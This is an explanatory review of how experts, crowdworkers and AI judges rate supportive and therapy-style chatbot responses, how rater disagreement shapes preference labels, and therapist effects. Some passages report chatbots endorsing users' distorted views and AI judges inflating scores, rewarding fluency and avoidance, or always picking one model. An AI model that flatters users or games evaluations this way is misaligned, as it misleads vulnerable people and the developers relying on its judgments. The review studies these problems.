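Once a written rule defines what counts as a good response, a crowdworker, a student trained in the scoring scheme, or a language model may be able to apply it at lower cost than a clinician. Researchers usually test these raters by comparing their scores with experts' scores. The result therefore depends on who the experts are and how well they agree with one another.

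### Two hundred conversations and three kinds of rater

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three experts, three language models and a varying number of crowdworkers rate 200 text conversations in which a person tried to support someone with a problem. The conversations came from four datasets, fifty from each, and each dataset had its own coding framework, or set of questions for raters. Some of the 21 questions were about behaviour, such as how much unsolicited advice the supporter gave. For others, the rater had to imagine an effect, such as whether the reply would make the person feel understood.

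The three experts were communication scholars, not therapists, and all of them co-wrote the study. Two were senior professors, and the third had trained with one of them. They knew the research on supportive talk well, but their agreement may partly reflect a shared academic tradition. We also can't infer from it how clinicians would have scored the same conversations.

Kumar and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa that weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Across the 21 questions, the median kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. Gemini's slightly higher agreement means little, because its scores were compared with the median of three experts, which is less noisy than any one expert's score, and its instructions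 included three examples that experts had already scored.

The medians hide large differences between questions.

| What raters judged | Between experts | Experts and AI judge | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
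| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding by paraphrase | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding (interpretation) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts agreed most about advice and questions, which a rater can point to in the text. Understanding is harder to rate because it depends on what the supporter grasped and how the other person took the reply, neither of which a transcript shows directly. In one Reddit exchange, the experts found a weak sign of understanding in the words "Being alone is difficult", which restated the person's feeling. A crowdworker gave the same reply the top mark and cited "I reconnected with an old friend". The crowdworker may have read that line as sympathy, while the experts may have read it as the supporter talking about themselves.

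The experts also agreed fairly well, at 0.60 and 0.65, on whether a reply would make someone feel understood or validated, although both are guesses about another person's mind. These questions belonged to a set of nine, and for eight of them an expert's other answers predicted more than 90% of the variance. The experts seem to have formed one overall impression of each reply and used it to answer several questions. They shared that impression, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they could tell feeling validated from feeling accepted.

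Crowdworkers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and they sometimes interpreted a reply in the opposite way. One supporter wrote "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts thought this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. Of four crowdworkers, one called it validating, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, one saw understanding in it and one agreed with the experts. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas no two experts split this way. But as many as 11 crowdworkers rated a conversation, so it was easy to find one who disagreed.

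Kumar and colleagues conclude that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their scores closes the gap with experts. Their own figures suggest that training may help more than this implies. In one dataset, the crowdworkers had received up to an hour of training and feedback on 100 practice annotations. Their agreement with the experts was 0.70 on warmth, 0.51 on exploring and 0.37 on interpretation, all above the crowd median, even though only one of them scored each reply. But the conversations and the scale also differed from those in the other datasets, so training may not be the reason. Agreement with experts may also be the wrong target. Where the people who had received the replies also scored them, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (0.33) than with the experts' (0.11), although Kumar and colleagues suspect that the recipients and the crowdworkers were both being generous.

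### Noticing when a reply takes the user's side

Suppose the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls adds that the friends only call out of pity. A reply can soothe ("that sounds exhausting"), reframe ("could they be worried about you?") or endorse the person's view ("you deserve better friends than that"). Endorsing that view may well feel kind, but it may also make the person less likely to answer the next call.

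In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) built a scoring scheme that divides each of these three kinds of behaviour into three narrower ones. Endorsing, for example, covers agreeing with the user's explanation of what happened, agreeing with their moral judgment of other people, and intensifying the emotion. Raters mark whether each narrower behaviour is present and, if it is, rate its strength from 1 to 4. These separate steps distinguish a rater who missed the behaviour from one who saw it but thought it mild.

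Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 respond to almost 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the responses more soothing. The friend responses also endorsed more and reframed less than the default ones, while the therapist responses did the reverse.

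Two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme scored 60 of the responses. Their kappa was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing. The endorsing figure is very uncertain because the sample was so small, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Still, even people with clinical training may find it hard to separate "your feelings make sense" from "you are right about what happened".

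Lay raters did worse. Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults through a crowdwork site, and about three of them scored each response. The single-rater ICC was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsing. By majority vote, the lay raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both trained raters had marked, and they seldom saw endorsement where both trained raters had marked none. They caught 86% of the soothing but also saw it in 41% of the cases where both trained raters had marked it absent. Lay raters seem to over-detect soothing and to miss the endorsement that can come with it.

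It is unclear whether lay raters miss endorsement more often than other behaviours. They caught 60% of endorsements and 67% of the reframing, but a sample of 30 endorsements is too small to establish that the first rate is lower. On the strength of endorsement, the lay average agreed with the trained average at 0.41, about the same as the 0.40 between the two trained raters. Averaging makes the lay raters look better in this comparison, but the low agreement between the trained raters also makes them an unreliable standard for this behaviour.

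Lay raters found responses from the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with mean scores of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They could partly tell the roles apart, correctly guessing which one had produced a response 48% of the time, against 33% by chance. Chi and colleagues argue that helpfulness ratings can miss an important change in behaviour, and ratings of how much people like a response do not record endorsement separately. But the friend agreed with the user's explanation of events only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did, so even raters who disliked endorsement would have given the two styles fairly similar average scores.

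Endorsement isn't always a mistake either. Someone who has been treated unfairly may need to be told so. Chi and colleagues did not measure how the responses affected anyone's mood or behaviour, so their study can show that a rater missed an endorsement in the text, but not whether that endorsement was harmful.

### What training seems to add

The clearest advantage of trained raters in these two studies is noticing specific things, such as a question that invites the person to say more or an agreement hidden inside a comforting sentence. There is much less evidence that training helps people rank whole responses. Kumar's experts did agree better than the crowd on a broad question about empathy, but they came from one discipline. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues, 2026), licensed clinicians compared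 pairs of responses from two models, with ties allowed, and barely agreed. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference, the judgment that a preference label usually records.

Psychology students with a few hours of instruction and regular supervision can score standardised therapy role-plays about as consistently as experienced therapists, though they have more trouble with the parts that experts also find difficult. *Evaluating Delivery of a CBT-Based Group Intervention for Schoolchildren With Emotional Problems* compared five student coders with an expert on videos of group sessions. The ICC was 0.60 for reviewing homework and for keeping the session on track, but only 0.42 to 0.52 for process and relational skills. A developer could probably train students to check whether a chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts,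 but it is harder to teach them to judge whether it asked in a way that kept the person talking.

### Where AI judges follow clinicians and where they depart

AI judges' agreement with experts also varies with the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, found correlations with experts from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. The low correlations were mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical texts scored on several dimensions at once.

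On Chi and colleagues' scheme, two AI judges did well. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the average of the two trained raters at 0.63 to 0.72 across the three kinds of behaviour. For endorsing, the figures were 0.63 and 0.65, well above the 0.40 between the trained raters themselves. Part of the difference is due to averaging. If two raters agree at 0.40, the formula for the reliability of an average gives their mean a reliability of 0.57. Treating kappa as a correlation, a third rater of the same quality should agree with that mean at about

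√(0.40 × 0.57) = 0.48

The AI judges still score higher, but the 0.40 is so uncertain that the comparison is only a rough guide. The two judges also agreed more closely with each other (0.75) than with the people. They may share habits that the trained raters lack, which makes a second AI judge a poor check on the first.

Clear criteria seem to help models as much as they help people. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early version of the suicide safety test, in which the AI judge gave the top rating 88% of the time and clinicians gave it 46% of the time. The judge never rated the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging, though clinicians did in 7% of their ratings. The clinicians matched one another only 36 to 48% of the time, depending on the dimension. In the later validation by Bentley and colleagues, which used the 30-item form, AI judges agreed with clinicians at 0.76 to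 0.81, about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. The conversations and the judge had also changed, so the form may not explain all of the improvement.

Generous scoring is common, but like a psychiatrist's strictness, it has little effect on a preference label if the responses stay in the same order. In *Mind Companion* (2026), which tested a therapy agent, the AI judge gave GPT-5.2 an overall score of 6.65, while a panel of mostly therapists and psychiatrists gave it 5.30. The judge and the panel ranked the systems in the same order, although the comparison covered only ten pairs of responses.

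The more serious failure is ranking sessions in a different order from the experts. Kiuchi and colleagues gave four recent models the transcripts that their Japanese panel had scored. All four rated overall quality 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than the panel did on a five-point scale. The table shows the average scores for the AI counsellor's minimal-instruction and structured sessions.

| Evaluator | Overall quality, minimal | Overall quality, structured | Partnership, minimal | Partnership, structured |
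|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 2.39 | 3.22 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 1.50 | 4.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 2.00 | 3.19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 1.94 | 3.83 |

On overall quality, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 favoured the sessions that the experts thought clearly worse, and Opus 4.8 barely separated the two sets. Subtracting a constant from the models' scores would not correct this. On narrower questions about the same transcripts, all four models agreed with the experts that the structured sessions showed more partnership, and they also followed the experts' order on empathy and on drawing out the client's reasons for change. There were only six sessions of each kind, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

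The models' written reasons suggest why this happened. They often credited a respectful tone, an orderly structure and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts complained of directiveness and shallow reflection of feelings. Asking the model again would not reliably expose the problem, because the models' scores were often very consistent when they rated the transcripts three times, including on scales where they differed from the panel.

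*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) reports a similar preference for smoothness. An AI judge gave its highest scores to general-purpose models, which responded to resistant simulated clients mostly by explaining psychology or asking for information. The paper concludes that this kind of judging rewards fluency and avoidance over dealing with the resistance, which may be right. But the clients stayed cooperative for more than 70% of turns with those models, and the scores can't be used to tell whether the gentle approach worked or the conversation never reached anything difficult.

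AI judges also agree less with experts on safety, at least when the judges are older models. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four AI judges with three experts who had psychiatric training. The judges ranked nine chatbots much as the experts did on guidance, with ICCs of 0.85 to 0.95, but the ICCs for safety were only 0.26 to 0.69. The experts' average safety scores for the chatbots all lay between 4.46 and 4.96 out of 5, so there was little difference between the chatbots to rank. These ICCs also describe averages over 1,000 conversations, and choosing the safer of two individual responses is likely to be harder.

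An AI judge can reach a respectable agreement rate by always choosing the same model. Beikzadeh and colleagues' AI judge matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the pairs that were not ties, slightly better than the 65.5% for an individual clinician against the majority of the others. But it chose the newly trained model every time. A rule that always picked that model would have scored the same, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was zero.

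### What agreement with experts is worth

An AI judge that follows the experts closely has still learned only what the experts think. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where they agreed with each other, and it had been given their scores on sample conversations. Under one of the four frameworks, supporters should avoid unsolicited advice. A judge that learned this rule would mark down the suggestion to send one friend a short text, even if that text got the person talking to their friends again.

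The correlations make the limit plain. Suppose an AI judge's scores correlate with the experts' at 0.6, and the experts' scores correlate with clients' later improvement at 0.2, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the judge has no information about improvement beyond what it copied from the experts, its scores should correlate with improvement at

0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The judge could do better if it rewards something useful that the experts overlook, or worse if it rewards something harmful that they ignore. We can't tell which from its agreement with experts. Raising that agreement from 0.6 to 0.9 would take a lot of work and, on the same assumption, would increase the judge's correlation with improvement only from 0.12 to 0.18.

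## What disagreement between raters does to a preference label

When clinicians disagree about a response, a developer usually averages their scores or takes the majority choice, and trains the model on the result. This works well if the disagreement is random error but badly if the clinicians have different priorities, and it doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

### How many raters an average needs

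A rater's score is the average score that an unlimited pool of similar raters would give the response, plus this rater's deviation from that average. Psychometricians call the average the true score, although it is only the pool's shared opinion. Averaging over k raters divides the variance of the deviations by k and leaves the variance of the true scores unchanged.

Across all eight factors, the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had a single-rater ICC of 0.269, so deviations made up the other 0.731 of the variance. Averaging the three ratings reduces the variance from deviations to 0.731 / 3, or 0.244. The reliability of the average is then 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.244), or 0.525. The Spearman–Brown formula, applied earlier to the Japanese panel's averages, gives the same result in one step.

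Reaching a reliability of 0.80, a common target, would take 11 such psychiatrists for the pooled scores and 42 for the boundaries factor, where the ICC was 0.087.

| Raters | Reliability, boundaries | Ceiling | Reliability, all factors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 42 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

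The ceiling is the highest correlation that the averaged score could have with any outcome, such as a later fall in symptoms. It follows from the attenuation formula, which *A standard for test reliability in group research* credits to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the outcome measure)

The observed correlation between the score and the outcome is highest when the true correlation and the reliability of the outcome measure are both 1. It then equals the square root of the score's reliability, which is 0.52 for one psychiatrist and 0.72 for three. If the outcome comes from a symptom questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8, these maximums drop to 0.46 and 0.65. The actual correlation could be far lower, or zero.

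Both formulas assume that the raters' deviations are independent, so a third psychiatrist from the same clinic as the second may add less than the table suggests. The ceiling also assumes that a rater's deviations are unrelated to the outcome. If one psychiatrist has an unusual view that predicts who gets better, that psychiatrist's scores can beat the ceiling, and averaging them with two colleagues' scores could make them less predictive. The ratings alone can't reveal this, which is one reason to weight raters by outcomes, as a later section discusses.

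Unreliable labels matter less when a developer only wants to know which model is best overall. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used MultiPref, which contains 10,461 pairs of responses that crowdworkers and screened experts had each labelled twice. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked six models identically. The small number of models helped, because the same disturbance would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models.

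Training also averages over many pairs, since a reward model learns from thousands of labels. A developer who can afford 3,000 labels may therefore do better with one label on each of 3,000 pairs than with three on each of 1,000. But nobody can then see where raters disagree. In PRISM, a large dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, each conversation has only one rater, so *Whose Gold?* could not use it to compare groups.

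### From agreement to accuracy

OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. We can turn this into an estimate of how often each clinician was right, but only with strong assumptions: every response has a right answer, all raters are equally accurate, they are as likely to err in one direction as the other, and their errors are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability p, and they agree 74% of the time,

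p² + (1 − p)² = 0.74

which gives p = 0.85. That sounds encouraging, and a majority vote of three such raters would be right 94% of the time. But p = 0.15 solves the equation equally well. Raters who are nearly always wrong agree with one another just as often as raters who are nearly always right.

Even if we rule out the second solution, the inference fails when raters share errors. Suppose one response in five misleads every rater, perhaps because it is so warm and fluent that nobody notices it endorsing a false belief. Raters always agree on those responses. If overall agreement is 74%, they must be right about 80% of the time on the rest, which is only 64% of the time overall.

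| | Independent errors | One response in five misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 74% | 74% |
| Each rater is right | 85% | 64% |
| Majority of five is right | 97% | 75% |
| Limit as raters are added | 100% | 80% |
| Two raters agree and are both wrong | 2% | 23% |

The agreement statistic is the same in both columns. Shared errors are also quite likely in this field because raters all read the same text, don't know what happened next, and often have similar training. In Chi and colleagues' study, even a majority vote of lay raters missed 40% of the endorsements that both trained raters marked.

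### Leniency cancels in a comparison

Fang, Hutson and Yu (2025), in *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement*, set out the model behind the kind of ICC that Jafari and colleagues used:

score = overall mean + quality of the response + leniency of the rater + everything else

This ICC counts differences in raters' leniency as error, but a rater's leniency cancels out when that rater compares two responses. If the variances are 0.3 for the responses, 0.4 for leniency and 0.3 for everything else, the ICC is 0.30. Leaving out leniency gives 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.50. Raters with a poor ICC may therefore be considerably more reliable when ranking responses than when scoring them, and the ceiling of 0.52 may be too low for their preference labels.

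A rater who stretches or compresses the scale also keeps responses in the same order. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a correction for each of 1,394 people who had rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100, with an offset for leniency and a slope for how much of the scale the person used. Raj proved that such a correction can't change which of two responses scores higher, as long as the slope is positive. In the test, the reward model picked the preferred response 68.34% of the time with or without personal corrections. The corrections did reduce the typical error in predicting the ratings themselves, from 25.5 points to 23.3. This modest gain suggests that differences in how people used the scale accounted for only a small part of the error.

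Leniency still matters when developers use absolute scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that, when people rate attractiveness, raters who differ in leniency can still pick out the highest-rated faces, but not the faces above a fixed score. A developer who blocks every response scoring below 4 for safety has the same problem. Leniency can also affect preference labels if the developer builds them from separate ratings of each response, as Kim and colleagues did for LLUMI. It cancels out only if the same people rated both responses.

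### Opposed priorities do not cancel

In the earlier example of the person who has stopped answering their friends' calls, response a asks what goes through their mind when the phone rings, and response b suggests sending a friend a short text. Suppose 60% of raters favour a by 2 reward units because they think the person needs to feel understood first, and 40% favour b by 2 units because they think avoidance gets worse with time.

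Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater in the majority group picks a 88% of the time and a rater in the minority group picks it 12% of the time. The pooled share is

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.58

A single reward model can fit this 58% only with a gap of about 0.31 between the responses' scores. It therefore learns to score the responses as almost equally good, although none of the raters thinks they are.

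Pooling also loses much of the information about how strongly a minority feels. If the 40% favour b by 5 units instead of 2, perhaps because they think a is dangerous, the pooled share for a falls only to 53%. The reward model still scores a higher than b, although the average of the raters' rewards now favours b by 0.8. A rater who favours b by 2 already picks it 88% of the time, so stronger conviction can add at most 12 percentage points.

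Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, in general, pooled training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average chance of beating the alternatives. They also showed that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to move the result. For instance, a clinician who thinks every response needs an AI disclaimer might reject good responses that lack one.

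A compromise can win under this rule even if few people want it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, but the medium summary wins because it beats each of the others about 50.3% of the time. The margin is tiny, so the example shows that this can happen, not how often it does. In another example, the winner changes when a third response makes up 4% of the alternatives instead of 2%. A developer's choice of which responses to show raters can therefore affect which one the model learns to prefer, even with unlimited labels.

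### Telling a split from noise

The 58% in the example could have other causes. Every rater might have a very slight preference for response a, or many might have no preference and pick at random because the form requires an answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two responses can't distinguish these cases, however many labels the developer collects.

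Letting raters abstain or call a tie would help reveal how many have no clear preference. Giving some raters the same pair twice would help show how much disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. In the 60:40 example, two different raters disagree 49% of the time, but a rater who sees the pair again contradicts their earlier choice only 21% of the time. The gap of 28 percentage points is due to those lasting differences. If every rater had the same slight preference, both figures would be 49%.

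Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data. Their proof also assumes that the second choice is independent of the first, but a clinician who remembers the pair will look more consistent than they are. A lasting difference may also reflect a bias, such as a liking for long responses, rather than a clinical philosophy. Still, the test takes little extra work, and it would have helped Jafari and colleagues, whose psychiatrists rated each response only once.

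### Averaging and weighting by agreement

Developers do not always explain how they handle disagreement between raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) names preserving disagreement or averaging it out as one of the basic design choices, and finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all.

Averaging is the simplest option. It needs several labels per pair but no information about the raters, and it reduces independent errors as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If the developer keeps the proportions, so that a 3–2 vote becomes a 60% label, the reward model is trained to treat the pair as close. A majority vote treats 3–2 the same as 5–0. Neither method can show whether a close vote came from noise or from two groups with firm opinions.

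Dawid–Skene weighting, a method from 1979, gives more influence to raters who seem more accurate. It starts with a rough guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote. It then counts how often each rater gives each label when the guessed answer is a, b or a tie, uses these records to recalculate the likely answers, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose that a rater with an estimated accuracy of 90% picks a, while two raters with 60% pick b. If a and b were equally likely beforehand, the comparison is

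a: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
b: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

So a is four times as likely to be right, although it lost the vote.

Dawid–Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated raters who made independent errors on items with known answers, and Dawid–Skene recovered the correct answer six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting. A simpler rule, which raised a rater's weight each time they agreed with the consensus, barely beat majority voting because expert and mediocre raters both reached the maximum weight.

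In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to preference labels for general chatbots, and also gave less weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. With DPO, this raised a Llama 3 model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered a Qwen2.5 model's from 78.2% to 77.1%. Reliability scores were unstable for raters who had labelled only a few pairs, which would be a problem for a clinical panel with little time.

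On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple pooling, and dropped the ties from training. In supportive AI, dropping ties could remove many of the responses about suicide and psychosis, where Jafari's psychiatrists disagreed most. The model would then learn least about these topics, where a bad response does the most harm.

The deeper problem is that Dawid–Skene infers the right answers only from patterns of agreement, so a rater who is right when most others share an error looks unreliable. Psychiatrist C gave nearly every response the same score for boundaries, so the method would probably give C's scores little weight, whether or not C's strict rule about disclaimers helps patients.

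### Modelling each rater

Instead of looking for one right answer, a developer can model how each rater chooses. Raj's offsets and slopes are a simple version. A rater with few ratings gives a poor estimate of their own habits, so Raj blends it with the average for all raters:

weight on the rater's own estimate = T / (T + V)

T is how much raters truly vary, and V is the uncertainty in the estimate for a given rater. If T is 1 and V is 3, that rater's own data get a weight of 25%. The weight rises as the rater rates more responses.

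*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a similar correction to combine mental health experts' judgments of five possible answers to each question. The answer that the question's author preferred always ranked in the top three with this correction, but sometimes ranked lower with a plain Bradley–Terry model. According to the paper, this is not an ideal test, since the question's author is one more expert with an opinion.

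When raters want opposite things, a developer needs a separate reward function for each rater or group, because offsets and slopes can't represent that disagreement. *MiCRo* (2025) assumes that the labels come from several hidden groups and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each. In the 60:40 example, such a model could in principle recover one group with a gap of 2 in favour of a and another with the same gap in favour of b.

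*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying hidden groups of raters requires them to rank three or more responses, not just choose between two. Shirali and colleagues found that even a little information about who gave which label improves training, but that separate reward models take a lot of computing power to train and a lot of space to store.

Training a chatbot to give everyone the same response still requires combining the groups' preferences. Shirali and colleagues favour averaging the rewards, under which a leads by 0.4 in the original example. But the Bradley–Terry formula infers the size of a rater's preference from how consistently they choose. It therefore assigns the same reward gap to a clinician who always prefers the better-punctuated response and one who always rejects the more dangerous response. Averaging these gaps gives equally consistent preferences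 equal weight, even when far more is at stake in one than in the other.

### Choosing whose judgment counts

Jury learning makes the choice of raters explicit. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for detecting toxic online comments. A model first learns to predict how each rater would judge a new comment. The developer then sets the make-up of a jury, for example half women and half men. The program draws jurors who fit that make-up, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with many juries, and takes the median result.

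When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The system predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that learned a single combined rating.

A jury for a supportive AI could include psychiatrists, crisis-line workers and former patients. The developer would need many labels from each group, and three psychiatrists would be too few to draw jurors from. The method also doesn't determine who should sit on the jury. In the 60:40 example, a developer could get either answer by choosing the jurors, although that choice would at least be visible.

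Jafari and colleagues propose that clinicians declare their evaluative framework before they rate responses. The developer would then keep separate labels for each framework. Clinicians who put safety first might prefer response A, for example, while those who put engagement first might prefer response B. A crisis line could give more weight to the framework that suits its work. This is harder for a general chatbot, because its next user could be in danger or just curious about coping strategies.

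The proposal needs several clinicians per framework, or the developer can't separate the framework's effect on the labels from the individual clinician's. It also assumes that clinicians follow the framework they declare. Developers could check this by comparing agreement within frameworks with agreement between them. If two clinicians who both put safety first agree no more often than two who declare different frameworks, the declared framework explains little of the disagreement.

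The last option is to send contested responses for further review. This needs at least two labels per response and enough reviewers to handle the disagreements, which would be 26% of responses if raters agree 74% of the time. Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion can settle such cases and warn that it may produce conformity rather than better judgment. They prefer to use disagreement as a warning that the AI should behave more cautiously or involve a person. They also point out that cutting a supportive conversation short out of caution may do the most harm to people with little access to professional care.

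Review also misses every error that the first raters share. In both scenarios in the table on accuracy, 26% of responses go to review. About 3% of the unreviewed labels are wrong if errors are independent, but about 32% are if one response in five misleads every rater.

### More raters, same opinion

Adding raters can make a label worse. If most clinicians overrate a kind of response, so that each has only a 40% chance of choosing the better of two, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of 11 only 25%. The larger panel gives more consistent labels, and its reliability statistics improve as its accuracy falls. Adding raters gives a more precise measure of the pool's opinion, but only evidence about what happened to the people who received the responses can show whether that opinion is right.

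## Whether some therapists get better results, and whether experience or training explains it

Many therapists have a record of how their clients fared, which is evidence that preference labels lack. If some therapists consistently help their clients more than others, a developer could recruit them as raters instead of choosing people by licence or years in practice. Researchers have studied differences between therapists for about fifty years and found them to be real but modest. Neither seniority nor professional training explains these differences well.

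### Estimating a therapist effect

Ranking therapists by their clients' average improvement would be unfair, because one therapist may see mostly unemployed people with severe symptoms while another sees milder cases. Researchers deal with this by fitting a multilevel model, which groups clients under the therapist who treated them:

improvement = overall average + adjustment for the client's starting point + therapist's deviation + client's deviation

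All of a therapist's clients share the same therapist deviation, and the client's deviation is whatever remains. The therapist effect is the share of the leftover variance that lies between therapists:

variance of therapists' deviations / (variance of therapists' deviations + variance of clients' deviations)

This is an intraclass correlation (ICC) like the one used for raters, with therapists in place of responses and clients in place of ratings.

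Saxon, Firth and Barkham (2016), in *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors*, applied this model to 4,034 clients with depression and their 61 therapists in one English city's public therapy service. Clients filled in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale scored from 0 to 27, at their first and last sessions. The model adjusted for each client's employment, ethnicity, and initial depression and anxiety. The variance was 2.117 between therapists and 34.641 between clients, so the therapist effect was 2.117 / 36.758, or 5.8%.

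A therapist effect of five or six per cent is a share of variance, which is easier to interpret when converted to standard deviations. At 5%, the standard deviation between therapists is √0.05, or 0.22, of the standard deviation of client outcomes. The clients of a therapist one standard deviation above average therefore do about 0.45 standard deviations better than those of a therapist one below. In Saxon and colleagues' data, that gap is 2.9 points on the PHQ-9, where the average client improved by 6.8 points. By comparison, clients who had CBT improved by only 0.8 points more than those who had counselling, after adjustment, and this difference was no longer significant once the model included how many sessions clients attended and whether they dropped out.

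Eight of the 61 therapists were clearly above average, with a mean recovery rate of 64%, and ten were clearly below, with a mean of 26%. The true gap is probably narrower, because Saxon and colleagues used the same clients to sort the therapists and to calculate each group's recovery rate. Any luck that helped put a therapist in the top group also raised that group's rate.

The adjustment also covers only what the service recorded. If one therapist tends to get clients who have no support at home, and the service doesn't record this, that therapist will look worse than they are. Some services nearly solve this problem by assigning each new client to whichever therapist has a free appointment.

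### Why the estimates run from almost nothing to 8%

Baldwin and Imel's 2013 meta-analysis of 46 studies found an average therapist effect of about 5%, as reported in *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* (Mehta, Constantino and colleagues, 2024). The individual estimates ranged from 0 to 55%. Small studies probably account for much of that spread, since a therapist with three clients can look very good or very bad because of one of them.

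Estimates of therapist effects also depend on statistical choices. *Heterogeneity in Patient-Reported Outcomes following Low-Intensity Mental Health Interventions* (Ali, Littlewood and colleagues, 2014) describes two teams that separately analysed the same American depression trial. One compared clients' scores before and after treatment and found a therapist effect of about 8%. The other used the scores from every session and found little or none.

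The best evidence on how the setting changes the estimated therapist effect comes from a single English service. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice-based evidence*, studied a randomised trial that ran alongside the service's ordinary work. The therapist effect was 1.9% on the trial's own six-month assessments, which was not distinguishable from zero. It was 3.9%, still not significant, using first- and last-session scores from roughly the same clients. It rose to 6.2% across all 110 therapists and 6,258 clients in the service. Trials take a narrower range of clients and often supervise therapists closely, which leaves less room for therapists to differ. They also seldom have enough therapists to measure the differences.

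On the trial's twelve-month assessments, the effect was below 0.1%. With 267 clients, that estimate is too imprecise to show that a good therapist's advantage fades after treatment ends. Nearly all the estimates here use scores from the last session, but someone choosing raters by their clients' outcomes would presumably also care about the following year.

The kind of treatment probably also matters. Mehta and colleagues analysed a Dutch trial with 59 therapists and 254 clients and found that differences between therapists explained 3 to 8% of the variance in outcomes, depending on the measure. The share was 2 to 6% among therapists following a structured CBT manual and 10 to 16% among those offering a more flexible psychodynamic therapy, which explores the relationship patterns behind a person's depression. This fits the idea that a manual makes therapists more alike. However, the difference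 was significant on only one of three measures, each therapist had about four clients, and all the psychiatrists were in the psychodynamic group.

Therapist effects are smallest in treatments delivered largely through a course or workbook. Ali and colleagues studied 1,376 people in Leeds who had guided self-help, group education or computerised CBT with some support, and found therapist effects between 0 and 1.3%. *Therapist effects in internet-delivered cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression* (Feliciano, Staples and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,145 clients of MindSpot, an Australian online clinic. Clients work through five CBT lessons, and a therapist contacts them weekly by phone or secure message, for an average of 111 minutes in total. The therapist effect was 1.5% for anxiety and 1.4% for depression.

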